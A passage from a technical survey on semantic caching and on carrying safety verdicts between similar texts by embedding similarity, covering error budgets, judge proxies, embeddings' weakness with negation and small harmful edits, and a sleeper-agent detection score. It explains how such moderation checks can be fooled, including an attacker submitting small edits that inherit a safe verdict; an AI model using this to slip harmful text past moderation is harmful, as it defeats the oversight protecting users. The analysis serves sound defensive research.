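where P is the probability that reuse is correct, s is the similarity, t is the similarity at which P is 50%, and r sets how steeply the curve rises.

The user chooses an error budget δ, say 2%. If P is at least 98%, vCache reuses the answer. Otherwise it calls the language model with a probability of at least ((1 − δ) − P)/(1 − P). Take a stored prompt with t = 0.90 and r = 50. At a similarity of 0.98, P is 98.2%, so vCache always reuses the answer. At 0.96, P is 95.3%, so vCache calls the model 58% of the time. It reuses the answer the other 42% of the time and is wrong in 4.7% of those cases, which gives an overall error rate of 2% on such prompts. When a stored prompt has few observations, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of the curve and calls the model more often.

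Schroeder and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct response is at least 1 − δ if the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and the S-shaped curve is the true relation between similarity and correctness. The curve can only rise with similarity, so it can't fit the radiator example if the hot-engine text is closer to the stored text than the paraphrase is. It also gives the same probability to all prompts with the same similarity. If 99 paraphrases and one minimal pair each have a similarity of 0.98 to a stored text, reuse is right 99% of the time on average but always wrong for the minimal pair.

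The error budget applies to all prompts, including those that get a new answer from the model. A cache that reuses answers for a tenth of its prompts could therefore meet a 1% budget even if one in ten reused answers were wrong.

### Surplus: pooling what the cache learns

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that vCache is more cautious than it needs to be. On three public sets of prompts, it used only 12% to 55% of its error budget. In 33% to 64% of its decisions, the nearest stored prompt had fewer than four observations, and in those cases vCache never reused the answer.

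Surplus shares observations among paraphrases. When a call to the model confirms that a stored answer suits a sufficiently different new prompt, Surplus puts the two prompts in one cluster and can use the record of either one when assessing the other. It then sorts incoming prompts into 48 bins by their estimated risk of a wrong answer and allows reuse in the safest bins first, stopping when the estimated errors approach the error budget for the whole stream. A stored answer can therefore be reused for a riskier prompt if enough other prompts have very low risk.

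Surplus also checks its cached answers by calling the model on a random fifth of the prompts it would have answered from the cache. Each error it finds this way stands for four undetected ones, and if the estimated running total exceeds the budget, Surplus closes the riskier bins. The estimate is correct on average whatever the order of the prompts, and it doesn't assume smoothness or independence.

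Cui and colleagues tested five streams at three budgets each. Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations. vCache did so in 14, and exceeded it by up to 43% on a stream sorted by topic. Sorting violates the assumption that draws are independent. Surplus reused 40% more answers than vCache on the three shuffled streams, but vCache reused slightly more on the sorted stream with a 1% budget.

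The random checks are the part most worth copying for safety verdicts, because they directly measure how often carried-over verdicts are wrong. They work less well when errors are rare. If 10 of 100,000 texts due for acceptance are unsafe, checking a random fifth of the texts finds two of the unsafe ones on average and has about an 11% chance of finding none.

### Agreement with the judge

vCache counts a reused answer as correct if it matches what the language model would have answered. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt vCache from its published description and ran it with five open models on questions that take several steps to answer from a database of changing facts. When they compared the reused answers with the true answers instead of the model's, 62% to 92% were wrong.

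The cache caused few of these errors. With a 2% budget, the most accurate model was right on 37.9% of questions without the cache and 37.7% with it. Most of the stored answers were wrong because the models got most questions wrong, and the budget limits only how often the cache disagrees with the model. Zhou and colleagues used a smaller embedding model and filled in some details themselves, so they don't present this as a faithful replication, but the explanation doesn't depend on those details. When they trained the cache on the true answers instead, it reused answers for only 3% of questions.

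Other cache experiments also use a proxy for correctness. *MVR-cache* (2026), a successor to vCache that compares prompts segment by segment, treats GPT-4o-mini's responses as correct. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) proposes having a language model approve reuse in the background, but its tests replace that judge with the benchmark's own labels, so the reported gains assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

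Cui and colleagues write that a budget is "only as strict as" the signal used to judge answers. When they replaced one judge with a larger, stricter model, Surplus and vCache both stayed within their budgets but reused only 44% to 62% as many answers as before. On web searches, the benchmark's labels were more lenient than human reviewers.

A similar guarantee for safety verdicts would also be relative to the judge. The ask-for-help theorems measure regret relative to the mentor, so an agent that copies a mentor who overlooks coded insults has zero regret when it approves them.

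The size of the budget also matters. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are unsafe and the judge misses 50 of them. If a system that carries over verdicts can disagree with the judge on at most 0.1% of replies, that still allows 1,000 disagreements, enough to include all 950 unsafe replies the judge would have caught. Limiting the additional misses to 10 would require a budget of 0.001%. Up to 60 unsafe replies could then pass, including the judge's own 50 misses, which would remain under an even smaller budget. Random checks by the same judge wouldn't find those 50, so finding them takes a better judge, at least for the sample.

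A judge's verdicts can also go out of date, as when Xiaohongshu added exemptions to its policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, and vCache has no way to retire old answers. Zhou and colleagues studied systems that keep a stored answer as long as its successes outnumber its failures. If a change in the facts raises an answer's failure rate from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the tally keeps improving. To detect that change quickly, a failure has to count about seven times as much as a success. In a test with 156 outdated items, simple tallies left about half in use at the end, while a rule that set the weights from each item's own failure rate left 2%.

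## Whether embeddings register negation and small edits

Rules for carrying over a verdict and for when to consult a judge both need embeddings that separate texts such as the cold-engine and hot-engine advice. Researchers have measured how much an embedding changes when a small edit reverses a text's meaning, but mostly with neutral sentences.

### Negations compared with paraphrases

The headline on which eight of nine models failed, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", was a hard case. Eight general-purpose embedding models did better in a larger test by Cao, which used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, usually by adding or removing a "not". When people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner 23% of the time. When people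 had rated them as only roughly equivalent, this happened about half the time, so the models tend to place a negation about as far from the original sentence as a loose paraphrase.

A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms, so a model has to match phrases such as "not hot" and "cold". The model must pick the one correct paraphrase from three candidates. The eight models averaged 59%, and two older ones averaged 33%, the same as guessing.

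Newer embeddings are not clearly better. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared two older sentence encoders, SBERT and SimCSE, with embeddings from five large language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test sentences around 1,200 chosen words, along with altered versions. The table gives the average angle between the embeddings of a sentence and its altered version. A smaller angle means greater similarity. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to 11°, and a cosine of 0.90 to 26°.

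| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | One word replaced by an antonym | Negation added | Whole sentence paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (older) | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE (older) | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.9° | 16.8° | 22.8° | 26.4° |
| LLaMA 3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| Mistral | 11.2° | 14.9° | 19.7° | 25.9° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 18.7° | 24.5° | 31.2° |
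| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

In every model except SimCSE, the negated sentence is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. In SimCSE, the two are almost equally close. The embeddings do respond to a reversal of meaning, since an antonym moves them further than a synonym in all seven models, although both edits replace a single word. But rewording a whole sentence moves them further still. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the large overlap in words obscures the effect of the one word that matters. The radiator example is the worst case, because swapping "cold" for "hot" is an antonym edit, which moves the embedding less than a negation does.

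The comparison is somewhat unfair to the five language models, which were trained to generate text, not to measure similarity. Cao also tested three encoders designed to measure similarity but built on language models. One, gte-Qwen2-7B, scored 82% on SemAntoNeg, far above the smaller models' average of 59%. The other two scored 59% and 55%, and one of these also had 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

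### A negation that passes more easily than a paraphrase

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence-embedding model. A 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98.

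These figures can go into the earlier calculation, which uses one judged text with a score of +1 and β = 2. The negation, at a similarity of 0.98, has a prediction of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so its lower bound is 0.53. The near-paraphrase, at 0.96, has a lower bound of 0.36. The rule accepts both texts, but it accepts the negation by a wider margin.

A more cautious band makes the result worse. With the multiplier of 4.26 that the proof requires when B = 1, the lower bound is −0.31 for the near-paraphrase and 0.03 for the negation, so the rule rejects the near-paraphrase and narrowly accepts the negation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if the two sentences really had scores of +1 and −1, the score function would need a norm of at least 10, and the assumption that B = 1 would be wrong.

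This is one long sentence on a neutral subject, and a single "not" among its 44 words has less influence than it would in a short warning. The near-paraphrase also isn't exact, because "may very well" is a slightly stronger claim than "may".

Cosine similarity did much better in a larger test in the same paper. Kersting and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences from US federal regulations, either rewording them slightly or contradicting or distorting them. They measured the cosine distance from each rewritten passage to the nearest passage in the regulations. A distorted passage was further away than a faithful one about 92% of the time. They note that the contradictions may have been easy to detect because the prompt asked for clear ones. A thorough contradiction changes many more words than the single word changed in the grant sentence.

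### Why training on relatedness has this effect

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace the problem to how models learn what words mean. A model learns about a word from the words around it, and opposites occur in much the same surroundings. People write about hot and cold engines and hot and cold water, so "hot" and "cold" end up with similar representations.

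The next stage of training does little to separate them. A common method gives the model a text, a partner that belongs with it, and several other texts that don't. If s⁺ is the text's similarity to its partner and each s⁻ is its similarity to one of the others, the model learns by reducing

loss = −ln[e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻))].

The loss falls when a text's partner moves closer to it or the other texts move away. In the standard version, those other texts are the partners of other texts in the training data, so most of them are about something else. The topic alone is enough to distinguish a paraphrase of the radiator advice from a note on tax deadlines. Separating "hot" from "cold" doesn't lower the loss unless the hot-engine version is among the texts to be pushed away.

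Insensitivity to negation is often an advantage for a search engine. Someone who asks when to open a radiator cap should find a page that warns against opening it hot, even though the page is full of negations. Developers also choose embedding models by their scores on benchmarks that consist largely of search, classification and clustering tasks, as Cao notes, so a model can rank highly while handling negation badly.

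### Present in the embedding, but with little weight

A high cosine between a text and its negation doesn't prove that the embedding has lost the difference. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) from the first section as a text and its paraphrase, and add a third number that is 0.5 for an affirmative text and −0.5 for a negated one:

- the text is (3, 4, 0.5);
- its paraphrase is (4, 3, 0.5);
- its negation is (3, 4, −0.5).

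The paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the text and the negation has 0.98, as in the SONAR example. But the sign of the third number always identifies the negation. That number barely affects the cosine because it is small compared with the other two. Multiplying the third number by four in all three embeddings changes the cosines to 0.97 for the paraphrase and 0.72 for the negation.

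Something similar happens in CLIP, which embeds images and captions in one space so that a caption can be used to find a matching image. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects. The shifts had a cosine of 0.62 with one another, so "not" moves the embedding in a fairly consistent direction. That direction is also broadly right, since used alone it ranks an image without the object above an image with it 70% of the time.

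In the full caption, the object's name outweighs this signal. When the caption said "no X", CLIP ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11% of the time. Its rankings for "a X" and "no X" were almost identical (correlation 0.94). Other researchers had fine-tuned five versions of CLIP to better handle negation or sentence structure, and these scored between 9% and 19%. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the caption's embedding that the object's name doesn't account for, the score rose to about 66%.

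Amplification couldn't help with captions of the form "neither A nor B", because the part of the embedding it strengthens pointed the wrong way. The best method for "no X" was to compute a score p for the presence of X and then use 1 − p, which gave 89%. But this requires a program to find the "no" in the caption first.

Results from other models are consistent with this. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also finds a negation direction in CLIP, by training a linear classifier to tell captions from their negations. In text-only models, *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) identifies thirteen embedding dimensions that strongly mark negation and more than twenty that mark the replacement of a word with its antonym. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports the same pattern for emotional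 polarity, which a linear classifier can detect in text embeddings but which has little effect on cosine similarity.

Embeddings may be less reliable at capturing which part of a text is negated. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examines two models that match text to audio. In one, descriptions that name the same sounds but negate different ones have a cosine of 0.90, almost as high as that of descriptions that merely share the same sounds. By analogy, a text embedding might record that advice mentions bleach, vinegar and a "not" without clearly recording whether to leave out the bleach or the vinegar.

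No learned kernel can restore a difference that the embedding has lost, but if the embedding keeps the difference and gives it little weight, a kernel trained on the right examples can enlarge it. The studies above suggest that embeddings do keep the difference made by plain negation in short texts, but they don't establish this for a changed dose in the middle of a long reply.

### Two repairs and what they cost

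Cao's repair leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding entries that help separate negations from paraphrases. For each entry k, Cao takes the amount it adds to the cosine between a text and its paraphrase and subtracts the amount it adds to the cosine between the text and its negation. Cao averages this difference over many training examples, then rescales the averages so that the largest is 1. The entry's weight is proportional to e^(a × v_k), where v_k is its rescaled average and a controls how strongly the weights differ.

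On simple negations, this raised the average score of the eight models from 77% to 82%, while their correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On SemAntoNeg, weights learned from only 200 examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. With 1,000 examples the average was 75%, which means the models still chose wrongly a quarter of the time, and more data of this kind would probably add little. A moderation system could apply the weights when comparing two texts and keep the original embedding for everything else.

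Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder itself. For each of about 31,000 sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions and two hedged versions, which add doubt with words such as "probably". The training used the loss given above to move each sentence closer to its hedged versions and further from its negated ones. Before training, the encoder MPNet placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

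| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search with negation) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation tests, including NevIR | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Text classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Clustering by topic | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Ordinary search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR example has two documents and two queries with contrasting meanings, and a model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet did worse because a model that misses the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, which is always wrong for one of them.

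The overall average hardly changed, but the loss in ordinary search matters for moderation because a precedent library depends on search to find relevant examples. The negated sentences caused most of that loss. In a smaller set of tests, training on negated sentences alone cut the search score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on hedged sentences alone left the score unchanged and did not improve the handling of negation. A system could avoid some of this loss by using the original encoder to find candidate precedents and the retrained encoder to compare them.

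The choice of training examples also affects which edits change the embedding most. Adding "probably" before "off" in "The power is off, so you can touch the wire" can turn sound advice into unsound advice, yet this kind of training moves the embeddings of the two sentences closer together. A safety team would need examples chosen by how the edits affect the verdict, and would have to pay for judgments on them.

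Having a model read the texts together works better than either repair. Llama 3 8B, given a NevIR query and both documents, scored 74% without special training, compared with 41% for the retrained encoder. It is a much larger model, though, and running it on every pair of texts would take about as much compute as asking a model to judge the new text.

### Small edits that change harm

An edit can reverse a text's meaning without changing whether it is safe. Both versions of the polar bear headline are harmless, so a safe verdict on one would be correct for the other, even though the negation studies count the pair as a failure. Many dangerous edits, such as increasing a dose or changing a chemical, involve no negation.

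In *MiSCHiEF*, Banerjee, Madi and colleagues (2026) built 190 pairs of captions in which changing at most three words turns a safe scene into a dangerous one. In one pair, a woman plugs either a lamp or a fork into an outlet. In another, a scientist either mixes or tastes chemicals. Each caption has its own image, and the two images in a pair are otherwise as alike as possible.

The test measures whether a model can match captions to images. Given one caption and two images, GPT-4o chose the correct image 93% of the time, while four smaller models scored between 45% and 59%. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4o had to match both captions to both images at once, it succeeded only 58% of the time. None of these tasks involves a safety verdict or a comparison of the two captions' embeddings.

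In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested safety judgments on images rather than text. They took real images that broke a written policy and used an editing model to remove only what made them unsafe, producing 1,510 pairs. Eight vision-language models, each given the policy, classified between 58% and 73% of the images correctly. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

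For one of the models, LLaVA 1.5, the higher the cosine similarity between its image encoder's embeddings of the two images, the more often the model got the pair wrong. Such pairs may be harder for any judge. But if the encoder is the cause, the middle view has a weakness, because a judge that relies on the same kind of embedding as the similarity check may miss the same edits. A new judgment gives more protection when the judge works from the original text or image without relying on that kind of embedding.

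Helbling and colleagues also found that adding edited pairs to small training sets improved simple classifiers built on image embeddings. This is further evidence that embeddings retain some of the relevant information, at least for images. Neither dataset tests whether a verdict on one text can be carried over to another.

### An experiment that would settle the point

Lu and colleagues ran the closest test so far of carried-over verdicts, using CoPro's unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites. But the rewrites weren't limited to small edits, and prompts may behave differently from model outputs. A direct test on outputs could go as follows.

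1. Collect safe replies of various lengths from the system to be moderated.
2. Write three new versions of each: a paraphrase, a small edit that leaves the reply safe, and an equally small edit that makes it unsafe. The unsafe edits should include negations, antonyms, changed quantities and changed objects.
3. Have people judge every version without telling them which reply it came from or what verdict that reply received.
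4. For each embedding model, set the cutoff so that 90% of the safe versions inherit the original's verdict, and count how many unsafe versions inherit it too.

The second kind of edit is meant to separate the effect of harm from the effect of edit size, which are mixed together when negations are compared with paraphrases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unsafe versions pass, the researchers would need to test 299 unsafe versions and falsely accept none. Even with no false acceptances, the 190 caption pairs in MiSCHiEF could only show that fewer than about 1.6% pass.

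The researchers would also need to know how often such edits occur among real neighbours. They could estimate this by sampling pairs of real replies above the cutoff and having people judge both. Suppose half of the unsafe versions pass. If one in a thousand close neighbours of a safe reply is unsafe, about 0.06% of accepted replies are unsafe, which is well within the 1% limit used earlier. If one in twenty is unsafe, the figure is 2.8%, which is over the limit. Ordinary users might rarely produce such edits, but an attacker who discovers that they work can submit as many as the system allows.

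## Whether embeddings separate harmful from harmless text on the same topic

Replies on the same topic can be hard to separate by their embeddings, even when most of their words differ. An embedding model will probably place advice on committing arson near an account of how fire investigators trace it. Safety verdicts can be carried over between replies on the same topic only if the embeddings also separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

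### Similarity to the average safe reply

Kadadekar tested this on model outputs with a simple score, the cosine similarity between a new reply's embedding and the average embedding of replies already judged safe. Zanbaghi and colleagues had proposed the score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. The score is appealing because it needs no unsafe examples.

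The replies came from three public datasets. People had labelled the replies in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe, and a jury of language models had labelled those in Aegis 2.0. To hold the topic fixed, Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. Kadadekar did not match the Aegis replies in this way. All replies to a given prompt went together into either the training data or the test data, so no method could succeed by recognising a prompt from training.

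The embeddings came from two sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, and two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Results are given as AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means unsafe replies tend to score higher. The ranges in the table cover all four models.

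| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe reply | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the reply | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Direction from the unsafe average to the safe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

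On the human-labelled data, similarity to the average safe reply was about as good as guessing at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF it did worse than counting characters, and on Aegis unsafe replies tended to score higher than safe ones.

The same embeddings gave better results when Kadadekar subtracted the average unsafe embedding from the average safe one and measured how far each reply lay in the resulting direction. A linear classifier, which learns a weight for every entry of the embedding from thousands of judged replies, did even better. So the embeddings contain information about harm when the topic is fixed, but plain similarity to safe text makes almost no use of it. Much the same is true of negation.

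It is less clear how much of this information concerns harm itself. With MiniLM, the direction between the averages reached 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF, only slightly above the 0.640 for style features such as punctuation, word length and lists. The larger Qwen model reached 0.738, which is harder to attribute to style.

### Why safe examples do not fix a direction

Kadadekar also proves that no number of safe examples can show whether the similarity score is higher for safe replies than for harmful ones. Let μₛ be the average embedding of the safe replies, a its length and e the unit vector in its direction. Every embedding has length 1 and the embeddings of safe replies don't all point the same way, so a is less than 1. The proof also assumes that a is above 0. A reply with embedding z gets the score z·e, so the safe replies have an average score of a.

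Now suppose a share (1 + b)/2 of the unsafe replies have the embedding e and the rest have the opposite embedding, −e. Their average score is (1 + b)/2 − (1 − b)/2 = b, which can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever the safe replies' embeddings are. Safe replies therefore score higher on average than unsafe ones when b is below a, and lower when b is above a.

For instance, suppose a = 0.7. If unsafe replies point along e 75% of the time, their average score is 0.5 and the rule works. If they point along e 95% of the time, their average is 0.9 and the rule is backwards. Someone who has seen only safe replies can't tell which case applies.

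The direction between the averages doesn't have this problem. If μᵤ is the average unsafe embedding and the score is z·(μₛ − μᵤ), the average safe score exceeds the average unsafe score by

μₛ·(μₛ − μᵤ) − μᵤ·(μₛ − μᵤ) = |μₛ − μᵤ|²,

which is never negative. This settles which way the score should point, but it doesn't ensure a high AUC, because individual replies may be widely scattered around the averages.

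In the three datasets, the safe and unsafe averages had a cosine similarity between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe average often extended further in their shared direction. Under these conditions, unsafe replies can score higher than safe ones on similarity to safe text.

The earlier Gaussian process example has the same weakness, because its prediction rises with similarity to a single safe text, regardless of where the unsafe texts are. Only the assumed bound B protects against this. Kadadekar's proof doesn't apply to systems that compare a post with individual safe and unsafe examples, as CaseLaw does, or to methods that also model how safe replies vary around their average.

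A fix that requires less judging would be to replace the unsafe average with the average of a batch of unjudged replies. If a share π of the batch is unsafe, subtracting its average from the safe average gives π(μₛ − μᵤ), which has the right direction but shrinks as π falls. When 29% to 57% of the batch was unsafe, this produced an AUC of 0.563 to 0.710. At 5% unsafe, the AUC was 0.460 to 0.563, close to guessing, because chance differences between the samples were larger than the remaining signal. Using 80 to 634 judged unsafe replies to other prompts, depending on the dataset, recovered most of the loss. Unsafe replies are rare in ordinary traffic, so someone has to find and judge some of them first.

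### How the choice of prompts inflates results

Kadadekar also tried using the embedding of the prompt alone to predict whether a reply was safe. On the full datasets, before any matching, the AUC was 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Even without using the reply text, this method scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the direction between averages in the table.

Prompts alone can help predict whether a reply is safe because some prompts get mostly unsafe replies and others mostly safe ones. On the matched data, the AUC from prompts alone fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both replies in a pair have the same prompt. On Aegis, it was still 0.621 to 0.649, so part of the high Aegis scores in the table may come from the prompts.

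The same doubt applies to tests on prompts pooled from several sources. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on embeddings from the model BGE, and these caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts in a collection drawn from five sources. The result is encouraging for use on similar prompts, but a score on a pooled collection can't show how much the classifiers rely on signs of harm and how much on the topics and writing styles of the sources.

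### What the separation is worth at a 5% error rate

The table gives the share of safe replies that Kadadekar's thresholds accept when they accept about 5% of unsafe ones, because an AUC doesn't show how many judgments a system could skip. An uninformative score would also accept about 5% of safe replies.

| Dataset | Safe replies accepted by similarity to the safe average | Safe replies accepted by the direction between averages |
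|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7%–8.2% | 6.7%–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9%–6.1% | 15.3%–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.4%–4.5% | 18.9%–29.1% |

The best result on human-labelled data was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model accepted 26.3% of safe replies without a judge, but also 4.6% of unsafe ones. If 5% of all replies were unsafe, about 0.9% of the accepted replies would be unsafe, just under the 1% limit used earlier. A judge would still have to read nearly three quarters of the safe replies. On BeaverTails, a judge would have to read more than nine tenths of them even with the best model.

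These figures also depend on using judged replies from the same dataset. When Kadadekar computed the direction on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.532 to 0.698. Differences in how the datasets define harm may explain some of the drop in AUC.

The audit compares each reply with averages over many prompts, whereas a moderator would usually carry a verdict over from the nearest judged text. Embeddings could separate harmful from harmless replies about arson well, but along a different direction than for replies about medicines, and averaging could hide this. Kadadekar did compute a separate safe-minus-unsafe direction for each training prompt, but then averaged these directions and got about the same results (0.614 to 0.743 on the human-labelled data).

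### Matched prompts from XSTest

XSTest, a collection of test prompts by Röttger and colleagues, isolates harm more sharply but contains only prompts, not outputs. Its 250 safe prompts use alarming words harmlessly, and its 200 unsafe prompts use similar words to ask for something harmful. For *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 more unsafe prompts so that every safe prompt had an unsafe counterpart, then measured the similarity within each pair in eleven embedding models.

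Unrelated prompts have a high cosine in some models and a low one in others, so the researchers rescaled each pair's cosine as (c − m)/(1 − m), where c is the pair's cosine and m is the average cosine for random pairs in that model. A value of 0 means the pair is no more similar than two random prompts, and 1 means the embeddings are identical. The table gives averages over the eleven models for four of the ten types.

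| What makes the prompt safe | Example of a pair | Rescaled similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A question about historical fact | Why Hitler attacked Poland / why he was right to | 0.637 |
| A harmless setting | Stealing a car in the game GTA 4 / stealing a car | 0.592 |
| A harmless target | Gutting a fish / gutting a human | 0.486 |
| A second meaning of a word | Killing a Python process / killing a person | 0.419 |

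Figurative language had the lowest average, at 0.359. The models do best when the shared word means something different in each prompt, because then the topic changes too. They do worse when the topic stays the same and only the setting or the attitude changes, which is the case this section is about.

Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to turn each of 939 other unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a small part. For each unsafe prompt, they took the similarity of the closest safe version, then averaged these scores. The averages ranged from 0.571 for LLM2vec-Mistral, an encoder built on a language model, to 0.732 for a version of SimCSE. A safe prompt can probably get closer than this, because GPT-4's changes weren't always small. For example, it turned a question about how to cause the most pain into questions about pain relief and comforting a friend.

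Neither test compared an unsafe prompt with a paraphrase of it, so the figures don't show whether an unsafe prompt is closer to its safe partner than to another prompt with the same harmful purpose. That comparison determines whether a verdict would be carried over wrongly.

Models trained on safety labels can classify most XSTest prompts correctly. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.6% for a guard with 86 million parameters. Such a guard takes the prompt itself as input, so its score shows that a small model can judge safety but doesn't show whether general-purpose embeddings preserve the difference between harmful and harmless text.

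*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) comes closer to testing embeddings. Tsatsos trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and tested them on types of XSTest prompt missing from the training data. The classifiers' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the prompt's characters.

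On a second collection of harmful prompts, ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that sound harmful, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20. The classifiers also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the classifiers partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Clusters of replies to a single prompt

One result looks much more favourable. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled 1,024 replies to each of several dangerous prompts from Llama-2-13B-Chat, embedded them with the same model, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. For most prompts, the unsafe replies formed compact clusters largely separate from the safe ones. The researchers suggest that the overlap in some plots comes from weak embeddings and that better ones would separate the groups further.

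If this held generally, a judge could read a few replies from each cluster and apply the verdicts to the rest. But the safe replies to these prompts were typically refusals. A two-sentence apology and a numbered list of steps for stealing someone's identity differ in length, format and vocabulary, so an embedding could separate them by those features alone. The plots don't show where a safe and informative reply would fall, such as one on how victims of identity theft can recover their accounts.

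Kadadekar's data help test this explanation because few of the safe replies are refusals. At most 5.1% of them began with a standard refusal phrase, and removing those replies changed no AUC for either type of average by more than 0.015. The scores of 0.588 to 0.738 therefore come mostly from comparing unsafe replies with safe replies that answer the prompt. That separation is much weaker than the plots suggest, as one would expect if refusals account for most of the clustering. The comparison is indirect, since the two studies used different prompts and embedding models, and averaging over many prompts can hide compact clusters around one prompt.

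Results from trained classifiers support the same conclusion. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, and counted a reply as harmful if it complied with a malicious request. Their classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their final performance after reading the first 30% of a reply. The opening of a reply usually reveals whether the model has refused, but it would seldom reveal a later error, such as a wrong dose in the eighth paragraph.

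Clusters of refusals are still useful. If a chatbot refuses the same request 900 times in nearly the same words, one judgment can reasonably cover most of those replies, and the judge can spend the time saved on the others. The system would need to check that the refusal continues to the end, because a reply can open with an apology and then comply.

### Intent and missing context

An embedding of the reply alone cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the same words. If a chatbot gives 100 people the same table of overdose thresholds and two of them plan to use it for harm, a system using any embedding model must either wrongly accept the reply for those two or wrongly reject it for the other 98.

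The same limit applies to prompts. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that identical queries can't by themselves reveal different hidden intentions. Any further evidence of intent has to come from the rest of the conversation or from information the system has about the user.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) proposes giving each conversation two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. The reverse happens when a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it. A precedent library with a single label per example would not distinguish these cases,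 so a verdict meant for one could be applied to the other.

Harm can also depend on the user's circumstances, even when nobody has bad intentions. Advice to fast is fairly safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the same health and financial advice with and without a description of the person receiving it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is safest, advice to highly vulnerable people scored 5 without the description and 3 with it.

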